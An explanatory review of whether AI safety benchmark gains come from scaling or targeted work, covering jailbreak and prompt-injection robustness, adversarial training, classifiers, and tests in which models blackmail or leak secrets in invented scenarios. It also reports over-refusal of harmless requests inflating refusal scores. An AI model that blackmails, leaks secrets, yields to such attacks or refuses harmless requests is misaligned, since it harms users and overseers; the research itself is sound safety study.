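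A model can look safe because it is incompetent. CroissantLLM, a French model with 1.3 billion parameters, gave in to only 8.0% of attacks, far fewer than GPT-5.4. But it scored 21.6% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%, and 62.9% of its replies to the attacks were irrelevant or incoherent. A panel with many such models would make it seem that capability harms safety. Choi and colleagues therefore count incoherent replies separately from real refusals.

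### Whether the tests measure safety

Even a reliable correlation is hard to interpret if the safety test measures something other than safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* looked for this problem in results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks, four because they barely separated the best models from the average one and four because they ranked models by whether they answered in the expected format. The researchers grouped the other 48 by the property each is meant to measure, such as bias, refusal or reasoning. If two tests both measure bias, they should rank models similarly and agree with each other more than with a test of reasoning.

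Tests of the same safety property often disagree. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tend to correlate more closely with capability tests than with other tests that have the same label. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reads carelessly.

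To check this, the researchers compared how strongly BBQ accuracy correlates with reasoning tests and with other bias tests. Ignoring sign, the average correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning tests, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. So when BBQ accuracy rises with scale, the models may only have become better readers. The evidence supports crediting scaling with the higher score, but not with reducing prejudice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also notes that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

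Knowledge can also lower a score. In another test, a model uses a list of attributes, including race and sex, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its score falls if its predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned more about existing inequality may produce larger differences and so score worse.

How a test is scored also affects its correlation with other tests. In a regression predicting how similarly two tests rank models, the coefficient for both using a language model as judge was 0.53, while the coefficient for sharing a property was about zero. When the regression distinguished three formats instead of two, both format and property mattered, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14. This effect makes both high and low correlations harder to interpret. Capability tests mostly use multiple choice or fixed answers, and many refusal tests use a judge, so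 a refusal test could show a low capabilities correlation partly because of its format.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* finds that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on a refusal test by making it refuse more requests of every kind, which takes neither scaling nor much of an advance in safety research. Anyone attributing a gain to either should look at several tests of the same property in different formats, and at a test of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

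### Newer models

The 2024 panel consisted of open models from 2023 and 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. The study's compute correlation is hard to extend to them because developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the parameter and token counts that the formula needs. Compute estimates for open models can also be wrong. A.X-K1, for example, uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for any one token, so entering the total in the formula would overstate its training compute about sixteenfold.

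A capabilities score needs only test results, so researchers can still calculate one for newer models. Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they extended part of their audit to 41 models from 12 developers, though they did not fully repeat the 2024 study. They measured capability with only two tests, MMLU and GPQA, and compared it with two safety results: how well a model resisted jailbreaks, and how often it avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in invented scenarios that gave it a motive for either.

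| Correlation with capability | Original 21 models | Enlarged panel |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 (41 models) |

Both correlations rose. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation for blackmail and leaks was +0.07. That would fit with developers having recently begun to train their most capable models against such behaviour, but chance could also produce it. The 95% intervals for both changes include zero, and the researchers don't claim that newer models differ from older ones. The +0.34 for jailbreaks would still count as low by the 2024 study's standard, which is consistent with its finding that resistance to jailbreaks isn't strongly tied to capability.

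*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* repeated its analysis separately for 27 models from before October 2024 and 26 later ones. Its findings held in both groups, so the models' age is less of a concern here. Across the whole panel, more capable models still do worse on tests of unsafe behaviour, which include one of weapons-related knowledge. The reversal that shash42 expected from unlearning doesn't show up in these results as a whole.

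Correlations with capability differ much more between developers than between the two age groups. Wang and colleagues calculated these correlations separately for the six developers with at least four models in the enlarged panel.

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
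| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

A single row is weak evidence, because with four models a perfect −1.00 comes up by chance once in 24 times. Each developer's models also differ in more than size. They came out at different times, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have put more safety work into their later and more capable ones. But if capability by itself reliably made models safer on these tests, there should be fewer negative correlations.

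Models with similar capability also behave very differently. Three models in the enlarged panel have nearly the same combined score on MMLU and GPQA, but OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The two tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so the models might still differ in other skills, such as planning. It seems more likely that most of the gap comes from how each company trained its model, although that training may not have been safety work.

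## How can a method's safety gain be told apart from its capability gain?

Comparing the scores of o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 can't show which technique makes one model behave better than another, because the models were built differently in many ways. A researcher can avoid this problem by applying one method to a single model and testing the model before and after. Its size, original training data and release date stay the same, so they can't explain a change in its score.

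A fixed-model comparison needs general tests as well as safety tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain why with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point, and model B does better on a safety metric but no better at anything else. Model C also does better than A on the safety metric, but it is more capable too. A paper that reported only the safety metric could present both B and C as safety progress. But C's effect on overall safety is less clear, because greater capability can help a model avoid accidents and can also make it more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend also measuring a method's effect on stand-ins for general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or reward in Atari games. They call an unintended capability gain a "capabilities externality", which means the same as capability spillover.

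Almost any extra training changes a model a little, so a careful researcher gives a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training and compares it with the model trained using the method. The researcher repeats the comparison a few times to see how much the scores vary by chance.

### The arithmetic

Ren and colleagues define differential safety progress as technical improvement that raises safety disproportionately, compared with a system's other attributes. Neither they nor Hendrycks and Mazeika give a formula for it, but a simple one follows from the slope of the regression line described earlier. Let b be the number of safety points that normally come with one more unit of capabilities score. If a method changes the safety score by Δs and the capabilities score by Δc, then

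differential safety progress = Δs − b × Δc

capability spillover = Δc

The table applies this to five invented methods, with b = 2.

| Method | Change in safety score | Spillover | Safety change expected from spillover | Differential progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +2 | +4 | 8 |
| 2 | +4 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| 3 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | +3 | −1 | −2 | 5 |
| 5 | +2 | +3 | +6 | −4 |

Method 1 adds 12 safety points, but an ordinary model with 2 more units of capability would have gained 4 of them anyway. Method 2 improves safety no more than making the model somewhat larger would have. Method 5 raises the safety score but leaves the model less safe than others at its new level of capability.

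Method 4 makes the model weaker, which should have lowered its safety score by 2 points. The score rose by 3 instead, so the method gets credit for 5. Developers might still refuse to use it. In the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method trades off strongly against intelligence or economic value. If it does, they doubt that it is viable under competition unless regulation requires it.

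The slope can also be negative. On tests of weapons-related knowledge, for example, safety scores fall as models become more capable. Suppose they fall by 3 points per unit of capability. A method that damages a model, lowering its capability by 2 units, should then raise its safety score by 6 points through the damage alone. If the score rises by exactly 6 points, the method's differential progress is 6 − (−3 × −2) = 0. Without the tests of general capability, this method would look like a successful way of making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

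### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the trend as a straight line, on which a point is worth the same everywhere. Near the top of a test this is doubtful. Going from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of the remaining failures, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines" instead. A success rate p has k nines, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

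so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. The rise from 94% to 99% is worth 0.78 nines, 17 times as much as the rise from 50% to 55%. A researcher who switches scales has to estimate the slope again, and a method may look better or worse relative to scaling as a result.

The units of capability must also match. Because the capabilities score is relative to a panel, the modified model must be scored on the same benchmarks, with the same means, standard deviations and weights, as the models that produced the slope. The score may still miss a narrow gain. With equal weights on twelve benchmarks, a method that raises one of them by a full standard deviation adds only 0.29 units, against 3.5 for a method that raises all twelve by that much. An improvement in a skill that none of the twelve covers adds nothing to the score, so it isn't counted as spillover.

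The slope is uncertain. If it is between 1 and 4, Method 1 has between 4 and 10 points of differential progress, all of it positive. Method 2 has between −4 and 2, so whether it helps is unclear. A slope estimated from released chat models is also likely to be too steep, because it includes the effect of their developers' safety work. This would give the new method too little credit. A slope estimated from base models avoids most of this problem if the researcher also tests the method on a base model.

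A result on one model may also not carry over to a larger one. Suppose a method adds 10 points to a small model's score, 6 to a medium one's and 2 to a large one's. Its benefit shrinks with scale, and a researcher who tested only the small model would miss this. A method's benefit can also grow with scale. Ren and colleagues suggest judging a safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. If a widely adopted defence makes models more robust as they become more capable, researchers can move on to other problems. The later gains would then come from scaling, but they would not happen without the defence.

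Some spillover happens outside the model. When Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in their questionnaire for a method that finds and removes backdoors, they expected no direct gain in general capabilities. But they noted that reliable backdoor detection could make armed forces trust AI more and so speed up its use in weapons. They still judged that the method reduces risk overall, a judgement that no before-and-after test could settle.

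### From vaccines to language models

The idea of favouring some kinds of technical progress over others predates large language models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that profitable technologies are difficult to ban, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, drugs and sensors before biological weapons. He called advances that help attackers and defenders equally "neutral" from a security perspective, except when responsible countries do the work.

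Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom and apply the idea within a single field, even to a single paper. They ask safety researchers to improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio while others advance capabilities, and they don't ask capability researchers to stop. "Ratio" is best taken loosely, because the capabilities score has no natural zero and an average model scores 0. Subtracting the expected gain, as above, avoids dividing by that score.

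Bostrom himself did not put advanced AI on the list of things to delay. In 2002 he thought that getting superintelligence early was desirable, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other threats. The principle of differential development therefore counts against capability spillover in AI only if faster AI progress raises total risk.

### How much spillover is acceptable?

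Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a moderate standard and a strict one. Under the moderate standard, a method should improve safety by more than its capability gain alone would. Under the strict one, which they suggest for more cautious researchers, it should have almost no capability gain. Method 1 in the table meets only the moderate standard.

One objection to the strict standard is that safety and capability are hard to separate in ordinary engineering. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a section of an Astral Codex Ten post, suggests that staff at DeepMind and OpenAI probably see building AI and aligning it as complementary, like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. It also describes the opposing view, held by many in AI safety, that the best chance is to delay superintelligence until someone knows how to align it.

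Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human ratings, has defended that work despite its spillover. One of his arguments is that avoiding the technique would create an overhang, a gap between what existing models could do and what people have so far got out of them, and that people would be surprised when someone closed it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes his arguments and rebuts them. It responds that early progress can look exponential, so even a small push may bring a lethal system noticeably closer, and that small pushes from many researchers would add up.

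Other people want to speed up certain capabilities on purpose. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post, discusses a project to improve language models' reasoning about questions that have no answer key, such as those in philosophy, in the hope that the models will help safety research more than capability research. Hendrycks and Mazeika take nearly the opposite position on value clarification, the problem on the 2021 list closest to this project. They want researchers working on that problem to use existing capabilities and not advance general research or contemplation skills. A fixed-model comparison can't settle this disagreement, because it would show the improved reasoning immediately but miss any safety benefit that came later through other people's research.

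Hendrycks and Mazeika also reply to people who say they must advance capabilities to study future safety problems. They argue that plenty of neglected safety problems can be worked on now, and that the rest of the field will produce more capable models anyway. They are just as sceptical of companies that want to race ahead because their own motives are good. They call it highly dubious that such a company could keep its lead, and argue that even if it could, more safety research might be a better way to reduce risk.

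How much the strict standard matters depends on how much safety research advances capabilities and how harmful that is. Suppose there is one safety researcher for every twenty capability researchers, and each safety researcher advances capabilities a tenth as much as a capability researcher does. In a year, this spillover would bring future capabilities forward by one two-hundredth of a year, or about two days. Even if each of those days did ten times as much harm as a day of safety research does good, the harm would cancel only about 18 days of the year's safety research. Under these assumptions, avoiding all spillover would hardly justify giving up good projects.

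If safety researchers' work advances capabilities as much as capability research does, the loss is about 180 days, half of the gain. If the field grew to one safety researcher for every two capability researchers, roughly the share that Hendrycks wants, the loss would be half a year for every year of safety work, even with the small spillover of a tenth.

The factor of ten is a guess, and people disagree even about whether earlier AI is harmful on balance. Bostrom's 2002 view would make the factor negative. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that another year of delay might reduce total risk by leaving more time for alignment research, but that the benefit shrinks as that research yields diminishing returns. At some point, the danger from other technologies in each extra year would outweigh that benefit.

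Spillover also affects policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that divides an AI company's compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested, fixing constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works sacrifices little, unless safety work also advances capability. Spillover changes how much customers lose under a rule and which rules are feasible for the regulator. These results come from a scenario built on assumed risks, so they aren't forecasts, but they give even someone who would allow spillover a reason to measure it. A ban on all spillover looks too strict on these arguments, while reporting it takes one more round of general tests.

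### Why researchers stop holding the model fixed

If everyone tested safety methods on a fixed model and reported the spillover, a high capabilities correlation would matter much less. Ren and colleagues doubt this norm can last. They argue that once a safety metric becomes popular, people will want to improve it by any available means, and the easiest way is often to use a more capable model.

One example is corruption robustness, the ability to recognise pictures despite blur, noise or bad weather. Early work proposed metrics that controlled for general capability, but later papers shifted towards metrics that correlate more closely with it. In a hypothetical case, one model recognises 80% of clean pictures and 50% of blurred ones, and a larger model recognises 90% and 60%. The larger model's accuracy on blurred pictures is 10 points higher, but blur lowers both models' accuracy by 30 points,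 so the larger model is better at recognising pictures in general and no better at coping with blur.

Ren and colleagues report something similar with BBQ, the test of social bias. BBQ uses ambiguous questions to test for prejudice, and its creators included questions whose answers are given in the text as a contrast. Scores on these easier questions have a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

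This is evidence that norms can fail, though not that they always do. Ren and colleagues mention that researchers who study how to detect inputs unlike the training data still commonly hold the model fixed. Their claim that the norm will erode elsewhere is a forecast about incentives, and a few cases support it.

They would rather build the control into the metric, so that it works even when people compare different models. They follow the example of a calibration metric that leaves out the part of an older score that rewards accuracy. A corruption robustness benchmark that scores the drop from clean to blurred pictures would also have to report clean accuracy, because a model that recognises 45% of clean pictures and 40% of blurred ones loses only 5 points but is nearly useless. A built-in control removes only the capability its designer thought of, so someone still has to check the metric's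 capabilities correlation.

Even with a perfect metric of this kind, researchers would still need the fixed-model comparison. If a new model scores higher on the metric, general capability is an unlikely explanation, but any of the dozens of other things its developer changed could have caused the improvement.

### Five possible verdicts

A fixed-model comparison shows what a method can do, but not whether the method caused the rise in scores since 2021. A defence that adds 12 points in a laboratory has contributed nothing to released models if no developer uses it. Explaining the rise therefore also requires evidence about which methods developers adopted and how scaling affects scores without them. In the table, "mainly" means that one source would have produced most of the gain without the other.

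| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Mainly scaling | Scores rise with capability among models built in the same way, such as base models or several sizes of one model. Targeted methods add little on a fixed model, or developers hardly use them. |
| Mainly targeted work | A method adds much more on a fixed model than its spillover would predict. Models without it improve little with scale, and developers used it in the models whose scores rose. |
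| Both | Scaling and targeted methods each produce a large part of the gain, or a method works only on models that are already capable. |
| No gain or worse | Comparable tests over several years show level or falling scores, or attacks have improved at least as fast as defences. |
| Cannot be told | No adequate test exists, developers don't disclose what they did, or good studies conflict. |

The first three verdicts all require a test that measures the property it is named after. A capabilities correlation among released models isn't enough to support either of the first two, because a high correlation may partly reflect safety work and a low one doesn't show that scores have risen.

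## Did robustness improve because of defences or because models grew?

Scores on robustness tests that use unusual inputs have risen mainly because models and their training data grew. Resistance to deliberate attacks depends much more on defences, although giving models more time to reason also helps against some attacks.

### Unusual inputs

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that "leveraging existing massive datasets is not enough to ensure robustness", citing self-driving cars as an example. They still expected data to matter, noting that data and parameter count largely determined how well many systems performed. They suggested creating highly unusual training data, since a system trained on more odd situations handles new ones better. They also asked for harder tests, on which accuracy drops sharply.

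ImageNet-A is a test of this kind, made up of unaltered photographs chosen because an earlier model had misclassified them. Across 63 image models, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 97.9% between accuracy on ImageNet-A and accuracy on ImageNet. ANLI is a similar test for language models. It tests whether a model can judge if one statement follows from another, in examples that people wrote to fool the best models of the time. ANLI's capabilities correlation is 81.5% for chat models and 74.5% for base models, so the correlation doesn't depend on safety fine-tuning.

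Ren and colleagues suggest that both tests may have measured something distinct in earlier models but now mostly measure general performance. This makes sense for a fixed collection of questions that one generation of models got wrong. Later models have different weaknesses, so for them the collection is just a set of hard questions.

The 63 image models include ten versions of the ResNet-50 network that researchers retrained with special techniques, several of which were meant to improve robustness. If these techniques had helped much more on ImageNet-A than on the ordinary pictures in ImageNet, the ten versions would rank higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, which would weaken the correlation. The correlation is 97.9%, so they can't rank much higher.

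### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that a better general model doesn't improve automatically. They drew the trend line that relates accuracy on ordinary pictures to accuracy on unusual ones among standard models. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on unusual pictures − accuracy that the trend line predicts

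This is the same subtraction as in the formula for differential safety progress, with ordinary accuracy in place of the capabilities score. In the invented example below, the trend line predicts an accuracy of 1.2 × ordinary accuracy − 40.

| Model | Ordinary pictures (%) | Unusual pictures (%) | Prediction (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Larger | 80 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
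| More varied training data | 75 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Special robustness method | 65 | 41 | 38 | +3 |

The larger model gains 12 points on unusual pictures, and the trend line predicts the whole gain. The model trained on more varied data beats the larger model on unusual pictures, despite doing worse on ordinary ones. The special method has positive effective robustness, but the standard model still does better on unusual pictures.

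Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models on natural changes, such as newly collected photographs, and most lay close to a line relating accuracy on the standard test to accuracy on the changed images. Methods that helped with artificial changes such as blur mostly didn't help with natural ones. Larger and more varied training data helped in several cases, but closed only part of the gap. Miller and colleagues found similar trend lines across many more datasets in 2021, with some exceptions. On such a line, a larger model becomes more accurate on both the standard and the changed images.

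OpenAI's image model CLIP, also from 2021, was well above the line. OpenAI had trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so the cause might have been the amount of data, its variety or the captions. Fang and colleagues tested these explanations in 2022 by training models on different datasets. The variety of the pictures accounted for most of the advantage, while the captions and the number of pictures contributed little. This partly supports the 2021 list, which called for unusual data and expressed doubt that quantity alone would be enough.

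A correlation of 97.9% can easily hide a few such exceptions. Suppose that 63 models rank identically on both tests, except that one ranks 15 places higher on the unusual pictures and pushes 15 others down a place. Then Σd² = 15² + 15 = 240, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 240) / (63 × (63² − 1)) ≈ 0.994

The correlation could stay at or above 97.9% even if three models outperformed the trend by this much, because it describes the typical model. Effective robustness can identify such exceptions.

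Robustness to unusual inputs improved mainly because of scaling, as far as benchmarks can measure. Most of the gain came with higher ordinary accuracy, so the spillover from general progress is large. But if a developer collected unusual images specifically to make a model robust, the gain from them would count as targeted work.

This conclusion doesn't extend to the events that worried Hendrycks and colleagues most. ImageNet-A has no feedback loops like those in the Flash Crash, and a benchmark can't include events that nobody has foreseen. These scores therefore don't show whether models have become better at handling such events.

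### Attacks on language models

The tests of attacks on language models give very different correlations, as Ren and colleagues found. Higher scores again mean safer models.

| Test | Capabilities correlation, chat models | Capabilities correlation, base models | Compute correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | – | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | – | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −79.2% | −15.2% |
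| Automated jailbreaks, set 1 | −42.8% | −78.7% | −22.5% |
| Automated jailbreaks, set 2 | −28.4% | −61.5% | −9.2% |
| The same harmful requests without a jailbreak | −18.2% | −65.5% | – |

Without the altered wording, the AdvGLUE questions have a capabilities correlation of 61.7%, so the alterations hardly change what the test measures. A more capable model does better on the altered questions largely because it is better at the task. AdvGLUE++ uses stronger alterations and has a somewhat lower overall correlation, but the correlation varies widely by task. It is 13.0% for judging whether a sentence answers a question and 74.2% for spotting duplicate questions.

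We can learn little about attacks from the base models' strongly negative jailbreak figures, because base models have not been trained to refuse requests. When one doesn't give a harmful answer, it has often just failed to give any useful answer, and more capable base models fail less often. The last row of the table supports this reading, because the correlation is −65.5% even without a jailbreak.

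Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and their correlations are much closer to zero. By the approximation used earlier for a panel of 26, the figures for the three sets of jailbreaks are compatible with true correlations of about −0.63 to +0.08, −0.70 to −0.05 and −0.61 to +0.12, and only the second range excludes zero. The later panel of 41 models gave +0.34. These results don't support saying that capability makes chat models easier to jailbreak, or that it reliably protects them.

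RuLES, which tests whether a model follows simple rules, shows a similar pattern. More capable chat models tend to do somewhat better on it, but the correlation between capability and score falls from 41.6% in straightforward cases to 16.1% when a user tries to trick the model into breaking a rule.

### The negative figure for image models

Ren and colleagues find that image models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do worse when an attacker can change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255 (a correlation of −41.8%). This may be because growth makes image models easier to attack, or it may be because of which models were chosen.

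Of the 64 models listed for this test, 52 are versions of just four networks, all of them small by current standards. The versions differ mainly in how strongly researchers hardened them with adversarial training. In symbols, adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its correct label and L measures the model's error. The inner part finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the error most. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed pictures. A larger ε gives a stronger defence, but the model has to ignore more of the fine detail that helps it recognise ordinary pictures.

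Most of the 64 models come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), which lists their accuracy on ordinary pictures. The table gives results for three networks, from smallest to largest, with ε in units of 1/255.

| Network | No defence | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 66.1% | 63.5% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 42.1% |
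| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 73.7% | 72.1% | 69.1% | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.0% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.4% | 60.8% |

In every row, accuracy on ordinary pictures falls as the defence gets stronger. If accuracy under attack depended only on the strength of the defence, and not on model size, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack would be about −0.73 across the 15 hardened models in the table. A panel built this way can therefore produce a strongly negative correlation even if making models larger does not reduce their robustness.

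The measured correlation of −41.8% is weaker than that. One likely reason is that many of the 64 models have defences far too weak for an 8-step attack. They probably all score close to zero under attack, which would make their ranking largely random. Larger models may also resist attacks better at the same defence strength, which would make the correlation less negative.

Results from further apart in time suggest that growth helps once a model has adversarial training. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports a hardened image model with 59% accuracy on ordinary pictures and roughly 27% under attack, with changes of up to 5 steps. AdvXL, a 2024 project, scaled up both the model and the data for adversarial training. Its best model has about a billion parameters and processed about 5 billion examples in training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues report in *Trading Inference-Time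 Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that this model reaches 83.9% on ordinary pictures and 71% under attack, with changes of up to 4 steps. The two tests aren't identical, and the newer one allows slightly smaller changes, but these differences are unlikely to account for the 44-point gap in accuracy under attack.

So the −41.8% mainly reflects the accuracy that models lose through adversarial training. This loss is smaller in larger models. Going from no defence to ε = 8 lowers ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy by about 28 points, ResNet-50's by about 21 and Wide ResNet-50-2's by about 16.

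### Larger language models without added defences

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied size more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They trained the models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and then attacked the models. To avoid mistaking ordinary errors for successful attacks, they counted only the texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack.

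The effect of size on robustness varied by task among the Pythia models. When the models judged whether a film review was positive, attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Larger models were no more robust when comparing the lengths of two words. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed, with smaller differences between sizes.

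The exception was a test of harmful requests on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, where Howe and colleagues found that robustness rose steadily with size. These versions had already had safety training, and the researchers think larger models learn more from it. Their experiments support this explanation, since larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. A developer who compares only finished chat models could easily credit size with a gain that depended on safety training.

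All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the results can't rule out a benefit that appears only at much larger sizes. But the results fit the forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum that general progress would barely help against adversaries, at least if general progress means larger models.

### More time to reason

Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them reason at length before answering. This counts as general scaling here because developers do it mainly to improve results in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

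Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning also protects two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from attacks. They did no adversarial training for the tasks. In many of their tests, such as solving arithmetic problems despite a misleading inserted message, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In an experiment with 40 human attackers, who didn't know how much reasoning the model was doing, longer reasoning helped, but only to a limited extent.

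| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks reused from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Each success rate comes from 80 prompts, so the fall from 36% to 19% is probably not due to chance, but the differences among the top three levels are too small to distinguish from chance.

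Longer reasoning didn't help when an automated attacker sought information for misuse. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the test's grader and the model's own policies, since some answers the grader marked as harmful may not have broken those policies. That may be true, but an answer that the policies allow can still give an attacker useful information.

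Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same division in 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, the share of inserted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its success at protecting a secret key rose from around 60% to 80%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

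The difference is probably due to how clear the rule is. In the tests with inserted instructions, the researchers explicitly told the model to follow no other instructions, so with more time it could check its answer against that rule. Whether a request is harmful is often a matter of judgement, and more time doesn't give the model a clear rule to check against. So even the gain on inserted instructions needed a small piece of safety work, though writing one sentence of instructions takes far less work than adversarial training.

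Longer reasoning can also create a weakness if the attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token of reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful or secret, then over L tokens

probability of at least one leak ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, this gives about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, when the researchers judged only the reasoning, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to inserted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. Judging only the reasoning sometimes overstates the danger, because a model may mention an inserted instruction there and then ignore it in its answer. But a secret key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the answer leaves it out.

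Longer reasoning alone helped much less against attacks on images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of o1 that can process images failed on 46% of attacked images with little reasoning and on 39% at the highest reasoning level shown.

### What defences add

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked picture. They compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Under attack, the versions' average scores on four tests of captioning and question answering were 1.0 with no adversarial training, 20.1 with an adversarially trained image encoder (the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers), and 61.5 with adversarial training throughout. The third version also had different pretraining, so this isn't quite a fixed-model comparison,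 but size can't explain the differences.

The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture, and measured how unlikely the attacker's desired answer still was after a long attack. The instruction raised this measure from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most heavily defended version, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the middle version. The undefended version became easier to attack, and the attacker succeeded outright.

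A newer reasoning model with 20 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. Extra reasoning added little robustness to the original model, but significantly more after a short round of adversarial training had hardened its image encoder. In this case, the defence and the extra computation improved robustness together.

Adversarial training has a similar relation to size in language models. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness but more compute, because every example costs more to process. They also compared what attackers and defenders spend. If the attacker's required compute A grows with the defender's training compute D as

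A = c × Dˢ

then s is the slope on a chart with logarithmic axes. With s = 0.5, for example, a defender who quadruples spending forces the attacker only to double it. The slope was below 1 for every model size in their spam test, so doubling both budgets favoured the attacker. Larger models did require more compute to attack in the first place, and if that trend continues, sufficiently large defended models could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from models with at most about 12 billion parameters.

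Adversarial training is also limited, however much of it is done, because developers have to decide in advance which attacks to train against. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which attackers keep finding new attacks. Defending against attacks the defender has not seen before, which was on the 2021 list, remains the harder problem.

Input-output classifiers are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block harmful ones without changing the main model. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that adding them to one version of its Claude model cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more compute. Since the main model stayed the same, its growth can't explain the improvement.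 However, Anthropic was testing its own product, mainly on requests about weapons, and four people got past every stage of a public challenge soon afterwards. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also used such classifiers on models released to the public.

### Credit for resisting attackers

Both defences and model growth have improved robustness to adversaries, but their shares of the gain differ by type of attack. Defences account for most of the measured gain against altered images and harmful requests. Without defences, larger language models aren't consistently harder to attack, and longer reasoning adds little. Against inserted instructions, however, longer reasoning has produced large gains with hardly any targeted work.

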